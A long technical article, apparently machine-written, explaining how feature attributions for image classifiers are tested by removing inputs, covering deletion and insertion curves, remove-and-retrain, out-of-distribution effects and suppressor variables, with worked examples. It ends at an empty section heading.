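# Testing feature attributions by removing inputs: deletion curves, remove-and-retrain (ROAR) and their corrections

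## Feature attributions and the idea of testing them by removal

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score that estimates how much that part mattered to one output of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and people view the scores as a heatmap over the image. Researchers use these heatmaps to find out what a model relies on. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a model trained on a small set of tissue images may pick up image-quality artefacts unrelated to the disease.

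A removal test checks the scores by deleting the parts of the input that scored highest and measuring how much worse the model does without them. If the scores are good, the model should do much worse.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, deleted the top-ranked pixels from every image in three datasets and trained new networks on what was left. They found that three popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking of the pixels, and usually did worse. Later work disputes whether this happened because the attributions are bad or because the test penalises them for something else.

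### What an attribution looks like for one picture

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses a photograph of a dog and a cat. The classifier, VGG-16, is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image. It takes in 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels and outputs one number per class, the class score, for classes such as "boxer" (the dog) and "tiger cat". It predicts the class with the highest score.

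An attribution for this picture is another 50,176 numbers, and it always concerns one class. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" should therefore differ, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, a popular method, gives nearly the same map for both.

### Seven attribution methods

Write $S(x)$ for the class score of image $x$, and $x_i$ for the value of pixel $i$.

The simplest attribution is the **gradient**, $G_i(x) = \partial S/\partial x_i$, which is how fast the class score changes as pixel $i$ gets slightly brighter. The gradient can miss an important pixel if small changes to that pixel don't affect the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to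 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the network's only input receives an attribution of zero.

**Integrated Gradients** is their repair. It starts from a reference input $x'$, an "empty" image that is usually all black, moves in a straight line to the real image, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

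In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is ½ and the distance is 2, so the input gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property known as completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calls approximate the integral. Because the average gradient is multiplied by $(x_i - x'_i)$, a black pixel always scores zero when the reference input is black. The pixels of a black ball on a white background therefore score zero even if the network depends heavily on them.

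**Guided backpropagation** changes which gradient signals pass through ReLU units. Computing a gradient means passing a signal backwards, layer by layer, from the class score to the pixels. The ordinary rule lets the signal through a ReLU unit only if the unit was active on the forward pass. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) also required the signal itself to be positive. If $f$ is the unit's activation and $R$ the signal arriving from above, the unit passes down $\mathbf{1}[f>0]\,\mathbf{1}[R>0]\,R$. The resulting pictures are sharper, but they no longer show a true gradient.

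**SmoothGrad** deals with noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image by an amount too small for a person to see and watched the gradient at a single pixel swing sharply. Their answer was to make $N$ copies of the image, add random noise $\epsilon_k$ to each, and average the gradients:

$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} G_i(x+\epsilon_k)$$

**SmoothGrad-Squared** squares each gradient before averaging. Nobody had published it as a method when Hooker and colleagues tested it, but it was the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code. **VarGrad**, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe, takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, write that variance as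 the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which ties the three together:

$$\mathrm{VarGrad}_i = \mathrm{SGSQ}_i - (\mathrm{SG}_i)^2$$

SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have similar formulas but can rank pixels in opposite orders. Suppose pixel A has a gradient of +3 in half of the noisy copies and −3 in the other half, while pixel B has a gradient of 2 in all of them. SmoothGrad scores A at 0 and B at 2, while SmoothGrad-Squared scores them 9 and 4. VarGrad scores them 9 and 0, because B's gradient is constant. Hooker and colleagues report that in many real images the mean gradient is much smaller than the mean squared gradient. Most pixels in those images are more like A than B, so SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad produce similar maps.

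**Grad-CAM** works further up in the network, at the last convolutional layer, where each feature map $A^k$ records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. It weights each map by $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the class score over that map's positions, and keeps only the positive part of the sum:

$$\text{Grad-CAM} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

In VGG-16 this gives a grid of 14 × 14 cells. To rank pixels, a tester has to stretch the grid to the size of the image, so each cell covers about 16 × 16 pixels.

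### Sign and texture

| Method | Scores | Typical map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | signed | scattered dots |
| Integrated Gradients | signed | scattered, with the image's own structure showing through |
| Guided backpropagation | signed | sharp outlines |
| SmoothGrad | signed | softer to the eye, but top pixels still spread out |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | magnitude only | concentrated on whole objects |
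| VarGrad | magnitude only | concentrated on whole objects |
| Grad-CAM | zero or positive | smooth blobs |

A negative score from Integrated Gradients can roughly be read as evidence against the class, because the score is a contribution measured from the reference input. This reading is often wrong for the plain gradient, whose sign only gives the direction in which brightness would have to change to raise the class score. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a white ball on a dark background would have a positive gradient and a dark ball on a bright background a negative one, though both are equally good evidence of a ball.

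The sign matters to a removal test because the test deletes the highest-ranked pixels first. In a signed ranking, strongly negative pixels sit at the bottom, below pixels that have no effect, so they are deleted last. Squaring the scores or taking their absolute values moves them to the top, and either gives the same ranking. Grad-CAM sets negative scores to zero, so regions that count against the class tie with irrelevant ones. Papers don't always treat the sign consistently. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes absolute values inside the SmoothGrad average, which makes it a magnitude-only method, while the original formula keeps the sign. Anyone comparing two published results for "SmoothGrad" should check which version each used.

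The texture of an attribution map also affects how easily the removed pixels can be guessed from their neighbours. The top tenth of a gradient map consists of dots scattered across the dog, cat and background, which are easy to fill in. The top tenth of a Grad-CAM map is a patch, perhaps the dog's head, which is harder to fill in.

### Why there is no answer key

Feature attributions are harder to check than a classifier's predictions, because people have labelled the images but not the pixels that the network used. As Hooker and colleagues point out, anyone who knew what was important to the model would have no need to estimate it.

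Human judgement is a poor way to test an attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients highlights pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. The network may be using the leaf, since context can be a good clue, or the attribution may be wrong, and a person cannot tell which by looking at the map. They say that every empirical test they could think of had the same problem, so they argued for their method from axioms instead. The speckle in gradient maps is ambiguous in the same way, because it may be an artefact or the network may depend on those scattered pixels.

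Faithfulness is the usual term for the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model actually uses. Sarpong and Commey distinguish it from plausibility, which is agreement with what a person would have pointed to. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an attribution can be plausible without being faithful. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, which destroyed what it had learned. The guided backpropagation maps hardly changed and still looked like sensible explanations. A plain edge detector, which has no access to any network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

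That experiment can expose a bad method but cannot rank the methods that pass. Planting a known cue in the data partly solves this problem. In one protocol that Sarpong and Commey describe, researchers insert shortcut words into a text dataset, confirm that the trained model uses them, and check whether the attribution ranks those words near the top. The correct answer is then known, but only for the planted cue. Removal tests are meant to measure faithfulness on ordinary models and data, without planted cues.

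### The common recipe

Nearly all removal tests follow the same steps. For the dog-and-cat picture they run like this:

1. **Score.** Compute the attribution of every pixel for one class, say "boxer".
2. **Rank.** Sort the pixels from highest score to lowest. Most tests remove the most relevant first; some reverse the order and remove the least relevant first.
3. **Mask.** Choose a removal ratio, such as 10%, and mark that share of the pixels, here the top 5,018. The resulting yes/no map is the mask.
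4. **Replace.** A network needs a number at every position, so a pixel cannot simply be absent. Put a replacement value there, such as the average colour of the dataset.
5. **Measure.** Record the class score, or the accuracy over many images. The model can be the original one or a new one trained on altered images.
6. **Compare.** Repeat everything with a random control, a ranking drawn by chance, at the same removal ratio.

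Step 2 keeps only the order of the pixels, so the test evaluates a ranking. Multiplying all scores by ten doesn't change the result, and a method gets no credit for completeness, the main selling point of Integrated Gradients.

The random control is needed because removing almost anything does some damage. A 20-point drop in accuracy means little unless it is compared with the drop from deleting the same number of random pixels. Hooker and colleagues added a second control, the Sobel filter, a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network. If an attribution method can't beat it, the test hasn't shown that the method benefits from access to the network.

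Much of the trouble starts in step 4. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected that the score might fall "simply because the network has never seen anything like it in training". An image with 5,018 grey dots is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model was trained on, and the model's output on it may be arbitrary. Retraining in step 5 is one response, but it tests a new model instead of the one being explained.

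### What the model uses and what the data contain

Suppose every boxer in a dataset has a dark muzzle and wears a red collar, and no other animal has either. A network could learn to recognise boxers from the collar alone. A faithful attribution for that network would rank the collar highest and assign no importance to the muzzle.

Deleting the collar makes the original network fail, which correctly supports the attribution. But a new network trained on the collarless images can learn the muzzle and do just as well as the original did. This second result shows that the data contain enough to identify a boxer without the collar, not that the collar was unimportant to the original network.

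Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one the attribution explained. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not fall, either those pixels were uninformative or the same information was available elsewhere in the image. Images contain a lot of this redundancy because neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

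The same disagreement exists in the theory of attribution. Suppose a model outputs its first feature, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and the second feature is always a copy of the first in the data. Changing $x_2$ alone never changes the output, so $x_2$ gets no credit under what Sarpong and Commey call the interventional view. It does get credit under the conditional view, because anyone who knows $x_2$ can predict the output exactly. Researchers have defended both views. The interventional view seems better suited to testing faithfulness, because it concerns what this model computes. Its drawback is that changing one feature alone creates a combination that never occurs in the data, which is the out-of-distribution problem again.

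Mutual information makes the data side precise. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label $Y$, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. If half of the images show boxers and half show cats, the label has one bit of uncertainty, the amount that one yes/no question can resolve. A collar that appears on every boxer and no cat removes all of that uncertainty, so it has one bit of mutual information with the label. A pixel set to black or white by a coin flip has zero mutual information with the label. If the collar is missing from 10% of the boxers and present on 10% of the cats, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so its mutual information with the label is about 0.53 bits.

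The amounts of information in separate inputs do not simply add. The collar and the muzzle each carry one bit about the label, but together they still carry only one bit, because the label itself is only one bit. So deleting the collar does not lower a retrained network's accuracy. Two pixels can also carry zero bits each but one bit together, if the image is a boxer exactly when the two pixels differ.

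Mutual information is a property of the data alone, so it is the same whether a given model uses the collar, the muzzle or neither. The accuracy of a retrained model is an imperfect proxy for it, because a network can fail to find information that is in the data. For example, a linear model trained on the two pixels that must differ would do no better than chance, although together they fully determine the label.

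## Running a deletion or insertion test on a fixed model

The removal test that takes the least compute keeps the model fixed and changes only its input. A tester deletes the top-ranked pixels a few at a time, runs the model after each step and plots the output. This deletion curve should fall early if the ranking is good. For an insertion curve, the tester starts from an emptied image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a good ranking makes the curve rise early. Neither test requires training or access to the model's internals.

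### From flipped digits to blurred photographs

The test began as a check on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes the class score backwards through a network and divides it among the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) tried LRP on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They scaled the images so that white was −1 and black was 1, and removed a pixel by multiplying it by −1, which swaps black and white. The network's output for the true digit fell quickly when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, and much more slowly when they started with pixels scored near zero.

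Flipping pixels works on images of digits because almost every pixel is black or white and has an obvious opposite. Pixels in photographs have no obvious opposite, and Bach and colleagues warned that covering part of a photograph with a grey box might hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, moved the test to photographs by replacing squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random noise. They removed 100 squares per image, or 15.7% of its area, on 5,040 images from each of three datasets, and repeated everything ten times because the noise was random. They also ran random orderings for comparison. Their summary score is the average drop in output over the $L$ steps and over all images, which they call the area over the perturbation curve:

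$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, and the angle brackets denote the average over images. LRP did better than two other methods on all three datasets. All five people who ran the comparison had also worked on LRP.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion metrics that most papers now use, along with an attribution method of the same name. The method randomly masks an image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the average class probability when that pixel is visible.

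Their deletion metric sets pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can usually fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Their insertion metric starts from a blurred copy of the image. On a plain canvas, the network might mistake an oval patch of restored pixels for a balloon, and blurring avoids the sharp edges that cause this. They add that blurring raised every method's score, but such a uniform increase is weak evidence that the test is better.

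| Method | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

The sliding window hides one square of the image at a time, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around the image. RISE has the best score in all four columns, but it also has an advantage because it builds its maps by blacking out parts of the image and recording the probability, which is close to what the deletion test does.

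In Petsiuk and colleagues' results, insertion scores are better on ResNet-50, the stronger classifier, but every method has a lower (better) deletion score on VGG-16. Their statement that the values are better for ResNet-50 is therefore true only of insertion. If a network's output drops sharply whenever inputs are removed, deletion scores will be low for any attribution, so these scores are only useful for comparing methods on the same model.

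### The steps

For the dog-and-cat picture, the test runs like this:

1. Choose the output to track. Petsiuk and colleagues track the probability of the predicted class. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, track its logit, the raw class score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. *TimeREISE* (2022), which deals with time series, uses accuracy over the whole dataset.
2. Choose the order, usually most relevant first. Kakati and Puhan also run least relevant first and report the gap between the two areas.
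3. Choose the step size. Removing 50,176 pixels one by one takes 50,176 runs of the model for a single image. Steps of 1% need 100 runs, and the 10% steps in *MambaLIFT* need ten.
4. Choose where to stop. Most testers empty the whole image, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. Areas with different stopping points are not comparable.
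5. Choose the replacement value. "Zero" is ambiguous here. Many image pipelines subtract the dataset's mean colour before the image reaches the network, so a zero written after that point is the mean colour and a zero written before it is black.
6. Remove the next batch of pixels, run the model, record the output, and repeat.
7. Compute the area under the curve, then do the same for a random ranking.

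Let $f$ be the tracked output and $T_k$ the set of top-ranked pixels after step $k$ of $n$. Let $r$ be the image that supplies the replacement values for deletion, and $b$ the emptied image from which insertion starts. The two curves are

$$D_k = f(x \text{ with } T_k \text{ taken from } r), \qquad I_k = f(b \text{ with } T_k \text{ taken from } x)$$

and the area under the deletion curve, by the trapezoid rule, is

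$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{del}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{D_{k-1}+D_k}{2}$$

The insertion area is the same expression with $I$ in place of $D$. Good rankings have low deletion areas and high insertion areas.

### A worked example

For example, the model $f = 5a + 3b + 2c$ outputs 10 for the input $a = b = c = 1$. The replacement value here is zero.

The right order removes $a$, then $b$, then $c$, and the output falls from 10 to 5, 2 and then 0. Dividing by 10 gives 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0. The three trapezoids have average heights of 0.75, 0.35 and 0.10, so the area is 1.20 / 3 = 0.40. The reverse order gives 10, 8, 5, 0 and an area of 0.60. The other four orders fall in between, and all six average 0.50, which is the expected score for a random control.

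Every ranking of these features scores between 0.40 and 0.60, so a deletion area of 0.45 is a quarter of the way from the best possible score to the worst, even though it is near the middle of the scale from 0 to 1. On a real network nobody knows the best possible score, which is one reason to report the random control next to every area. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) gives insertion scores for random rankings on four networks, ranging from 0.115 to 0.233. On one of the networks, multiplying the gradient by the input scored 0.194, which is worse than the random ranking's 0.233.

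How the area is computed matters when there are few steps. Some papers average the heights of the curve, leaving out the starting point. In the example, this gives 0.77 for insertion in the right order, while the trapezoid rule gives 0.60. For a curve that runs from 0 to 1 in $n$ steps, the difference is $1/(2n)$, which is 0.05 with ten steps and 0.005 with a hundred.

### When insertion repeats deletion

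Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, show that the two areas can be the same measurement. Their deletion curve removes the least relevant pixels first and plots one minus the output. If both curves share one replacement value, removing everything except the top 100 pixels produces the same image as inserting the top 100. The two curves therefore pass through the same images in opposite directions, and

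$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{ins}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{del}}$$

for any model whose output lies between 0 and 1.

The deletion curve in *RISE* removes the most relevant pixels first, so it passes through different images from the insertion curve, and the identity needs a stronger assumption. It holds if the model is additive, meaning that each feature contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others, and if the output runs from 1 on the full input to 0 on the empty one. The worked example meets both conditions once its outputs are divided by 10. Inserting $a$, $b$ and $c$ in that order gives outputs of 0, 5, 8 and 10. After the division, the area under this curve is 0.60, which is one minus the deletion area of 0.40.

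Real networks are not additive. Suppose $f = \max(a, b)$ at $a = b = 1$, where either feature is enough, like the boxers' collar and muzzle. Deletion gives outputs of 1, 1, 0 and insertion gives 0, 1, 1, so the area under each curve is 0.75. If the model needs both features, as with $f = \min(a, b)$, each area is 0.25. The deletion score depends on the model's output on the low-ranked features alone, and the insertion score depends on its output on the top-ranked ones alone, so it is worth running both tests.

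Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, use the same random noise as the fill in both tests, so their results show how far a real classifier departs from the additive case. On FMNIST, a set of small clothing images, a random ranking scored 0.311 for deletion and 0.312 for insertion. For an additive classifier, these two areas would sum to the output on the intact image plus the output on pure noise. That total should be near 1 or above for a classifier that is 94% accurate and reasonably confident. The actual sum is 0.62, probably because this classifier needs many pixels at once, as in the $\min$ example.

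Most testers follow *RISE* and use zero for deletion and blur for insertion. With these different baselines, the identity fails even for additive models. Suppose that blurring leaves half of each feature's value in the worked example. Insertion in the right order then gives outputs of 5, 7.5, 9 and 10, and an area of 0.80, while the reverse order gives an area of 0.70. Every insertion score rises, and the gap between the best and worst rankings halves.

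This affects papers that combine the two tests into one number. Møller and colleagues subtract the deletion area from the insertion area. A random ranking would average zero on that scale if both tests used the same replacement value, but in the half-blurred example it would average 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The gap that Kakati and Puhan report avoids this problem because they use one replacement value for both orders, which makes least-relevant-first deletion the same as insertion in reverse. Their random control scored 0.010, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

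### Probability, logit or accuracy

Probabilities saturate, so once a network gives a class a probability near 1, removing a lot of evidence hardly changes it. If the output $f$ of the worked example is a logit and the only competing class has a logit fixed at 0, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-f})$. Deleting $a$ halves the logit from 10 to 5 but lowers the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.993. The deletion area is 0.87 for the right order and 0.91 for the reverse, so the gap between the two orders shrinks from 0.20 to 0.04.

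A probability also depends on the other classes. If deleting part of the dog makes the cat more prominent, the probability of "boxer" can fall while its logit stays the same. This fall should count if the attribution is meant to explain why the network chose "boxer" over "tiger cat", but not if it is meant to explain the boxer score alone. Most gradient-based methods explain the class score, so the logit suits them better. Bach and colleagues plotted both outputs for their example digits.

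Logits, however, have no fixed scale, so images with large logits dominate the average unless the tester divides each curve by its starting value. Accuracy avoids this problem because each image counts only as right or wrong, but it does not change until the predicted class changes.

### Averaging over images

The curve for a single image is jagged, so papers usually report an average over hundreds or thousands of images. The average of the areas equals the area under the average curve, but the average curve can have a shape that no single image's curve has. For example, if the output for each image drops from 1 to 0 in one step, and those steps are spread evenly over the removal ratios, the average curve is a straight line.

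An average can also hide how often a method fails. Kakati and Puhan tested Integrated Gradients on 1,000 images with VMamba, a recent image network, using the mean colour as the reference input. The gap between the two removal orders averaged 0.42, clearly above zero, but it was positive for only 58% of the images, compared with 50% for random rankings. For the other 42%, removing the "least relevant" pixels did at least as much damage as removing the "most relevant" ones. Kakati and Puhan's own method had a positive gap on 99.8% of the images. Few papers report this percentage, though it requires no extra computation.

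### Pixels or patches

Removing patches saves time, but the test can still be slow. In 2015, Samek and colleagues needed about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation to run it for two settings, even with only 100 patches per image.

Removing patches instead of single pixels also affects some attribution methods more than others. The tester has to combine pixel scores into patch scores, for instance by adding them up, which makes positive and negative scores within a patch cancel. Combining the scores loses much of the detail in a gradient map but little in a Grad-CAM map, which is already coarse.

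Removing single pixels can lower the class score while barely changing how the image looks. In their later review, Samek and colleagues removed pixels one at a time and filled the holes with a simple inpainting algorithm. Of the three methods they compared, Integrated Gradients had by far the fastest initial drop, and then its curve levelled off. In one example, a photograph of a Greater Swiss mountain dog looked almost untouched after losing 10% of its pixels, yet most of its class score was gone. They concluded that the method had in effect built an adversarial example, an image altered to fool the network with little visible change. The early drop would still reduce the area under the curve and so improve the method's result.

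Deletion and insertion can also favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid on which its attribution method scores an image, and found that finer grids improved deletion scores while coarser grids improved insertion scores. It attributes this to spread-out maps restoring parts from across the image early on, which helps when the starting image is black. Both that paper and *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* prefer deletion because the early steps of deletion stay close to the real photograph. *Look at the Variance!* adds that the first steps largely determine both scores.

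### Current use

Deletion and insertion scores are still the usual evidence for a new attribution method. They make up most of the quantitative evidence in Li and Ting's paper, accepted as an oral presentation at AAAI-26, which covers ten datasets of tables, text and images. SHAP, one of the best-known attribution methods, had an average insertion score of 0.546 in that paper, below the 0.584 for the random rankings included as a control. The main result for *MambaLIFT*, from November 2026, is also a deletion score, although its lead over the next-best method shrinks when the deleted parts of an image are blurred instead of filled with the mean colour.

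Researchers also use the test to judge other measures of explanation quality. In *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025) proposed a new measure and checked whether it favoured the same settings as pixel flipping.

Researchers have also started to use the scores to tune and train attribution methods. Li and Ting tuned every method they compared for deletion and insertion scores on a separate set of examples. Kakati and Puhan chose the settings for their method and its closest rival by deletion score on 1,000 images kept out of the final test. Møller and colleagues went further and trained a network to produce attributions that maximise the score directly.

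## Telling lost information from unfamiliar input

When a model's output drops after part of an image is deleted, the deletion may have removed evidence the model was using, or it may have produced an image unlike any in the training data. A removal test should measure only the effect of the lost evidence, but a deletion curve combines both effects.

Unfamiliar images can raise a model's output as well as lower it. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite a handwritten-digit classifier that assigned random noise to a digit with 91% confidence. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), an algorithm searching for the mask that most lowered a network's score tended to find finely patterned masks that triggered errors in the network, especially when masked areas were filled with noise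 or a constant colour.

### Ninety per cent of the pixels

Hooker and colleagues showed that accuracy after removing pixels can depend heavily on whether the model is retrained. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 network trained on ordinary images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. New networks trained on images altered in the same way averaged 63.53%. Most of the information about the class was therefore still in the images, but the original network could not use it.

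But the 63-point gap may reflect lost evidence as well as unfamiliar input. The original network may have relied on fine edges and textures that random deletion destroys, while the new networks learned to work from the scattered pixels that remain. Losing those textures would remove evidence the original network used, even if another network can do without them. Hooker and colleagues write only that a large drop without retraining "might" come from the shift in distribution.

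They saw the same contrast with attributions. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all seemed to work on the fixed network, but did worse than random deletion after retraining. Later authors have largely accepted this explanation. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (November 2026) still credited this work with showing that the drop "conflates importance with distribution shift".

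### The sixteen-feature test

Hooker and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset in which they knew the informative features. Each example has 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

The label depends only on the signal $z$. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ has only four nonzero entries, so only four features contain the signal. A much stronger disturbance $\eta$ enters all 16 features through $\mathbf{d}$, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is a little noise. All the random values come from a standard normal distribution.

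Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model by least squares and tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 features without signal first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features in that order, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left. They concluded that only retraining had exposed the bad ranking.

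This argument assumes that the fitted model has no use for the 12 features, but it does. Suppose $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is independent noise for each feature. Least-squares weights are proportional to the inverse covariance of the features times their covariance with the label. The covariance with the label points along $\mathbf{a}$, and the disturbance and noise together have covariance $\mathbf{d}\mathbf{d}^\top + 0.01\,\mathbf{I}$. The signal's own variance only rescales the answer, so

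$$\mathbf{w} \;\propto\; \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{d}\,\frac{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{a}}{|\mathbf{d}|^2 + 0.01}$$

The second term remains where $\mathbf{a}$ is zero, so the 12 features get nonzero weights unless $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{a}$ is zero. The model uses these features to cancel $\eta$.

For example, let the four nonzero entries of $\mathbf{a}$ all be 1, and let $\mathbf{d}$ be 1 everywhere except for a −1 at the fourth feature. The weights are then about 0.875 for the first three features, 1.125 for the fourth and −0.125 for each of the other 12. The disturbance cancels because 3 × 0.875 − 1.125 − 12 × 0.125 = 0. Setting the 12 features to zero leaves a disturbance of $1.5\eta$ and a signal of only $0.375z$, and accuracy falls from 85% to 58%. Retraining changes the four remaining weights to about 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which cancels the disturbance again and raises accuracy to 83%.

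So at least part of the drop on the fixed model comes from its reliance on the removed features. A linear model applies the same weights to every input, including unusual ones. But the altered inputs are still unfamiliar, because a large disturbance always affected all 16 features during training. Even here, lost evidence and unfamiliar input are hard to separate, since the 12 features help only by varying with the other four.

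The fixed-model test also scores the right ranking above the worst one in this example. Deleting one informative feature lowers accuracy to 60% or less, while deleting one of the 12 lowers it only to 82%. A tester who looked only at the worst ranking's curve would be misled, but would see the problem by comparing it with the right ranking's curve.

Retraining does not always restore the accuracy. If every entry of $\mathbf{d}$ is 1, the four informative features contain the signal and the disturbance in the same proportion, so no weighting of those features can separate the two.

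| | $\mathbf{d}$ with one −1 | $\mathbf{d}$ all ones |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 features | 85% | 83% |
| 12 features deleted, same model | 58% | 53% |
| 12 features deleted, retrained model | 83% | 53% |

A random draw would almost never produce the right-hand column exactly, but the column shows what retraining measures. Let $X_D$ be the deleted features and $X_K$ the kept ones. The retrained accuracy depends on $I(X_D;Y \mid X_K)$, the information about the label $Y$ that the deleted features add to the kept ones, regardless of which features the original model used.

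### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call features like these 12 suppressor variables. They have no association with the label, but a model can use them to remove noise from other features.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers about such features. Suppose one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so it gives both equally large weights. In another example, the uninformative channel has twice the weight of the informative one, and using it raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the label from 0.83 to 0.92. A surgeon who used such weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place.

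Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues made the same point in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), using a two-feature dataset very similar to the sixteen-feature one. They concluded that the disturbance largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. Three of the four people who published the sixteen-feature test had worked on that paper, so it is surprising that the test counts any reliance on the 12 features as an error.

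Images can contain suppressors too. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) suggest lighting as an example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A pale muzzle at dusk may look as dark as a boxer's muzzle at noon, and a network could use the brightness of the grass to tell them apart. Deleting the grass would then cause mistakes, even though the grass alone carries no information about the breed.

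Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated the size of the effect for a simple linear classifier. Their first feature is the label, coded as ±1, plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$. Their second feature is pure noise with standard deviation $s_2$, and $c$ is the correlation between the two noises. They remove a feature by setting its weight to zero, and measure how much the mean squared error rises. For the suppressor, the rise is

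$$\alpha^2c^2s_1^2, \qquad \text{where } \alpha^2 = \frac{1}{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}$$

This is above zero whenever the noises are correlated. With $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, removing the suppressor adds 0.25 to the error, compared with 1.02 for the informative feature.

The 2024 paper by Haufe and colleagues treats this as a defect of removal tests, with or without retraining, because attribution methods that highlight suppressors will look faithful. Whether it is a defect depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the label, and that influence on the model's decision is not enough. Faithfulness, however, concerns what the model uses. If a network uses the grass to correct for lighting, an attribution that highlights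 the grass is faithful and should score well on a fixed-model test, but it would be a mistake to conclude that grass is a sign of a boxer.

Even the word "uses" is slightly ambiguous here. If the light in the scene dimmed, the grass and the muzzle would darken together, and the network's output would barely change. The output changes only when someone edits the grass alone, as a removal test does.

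### The case for keeping the model fixed

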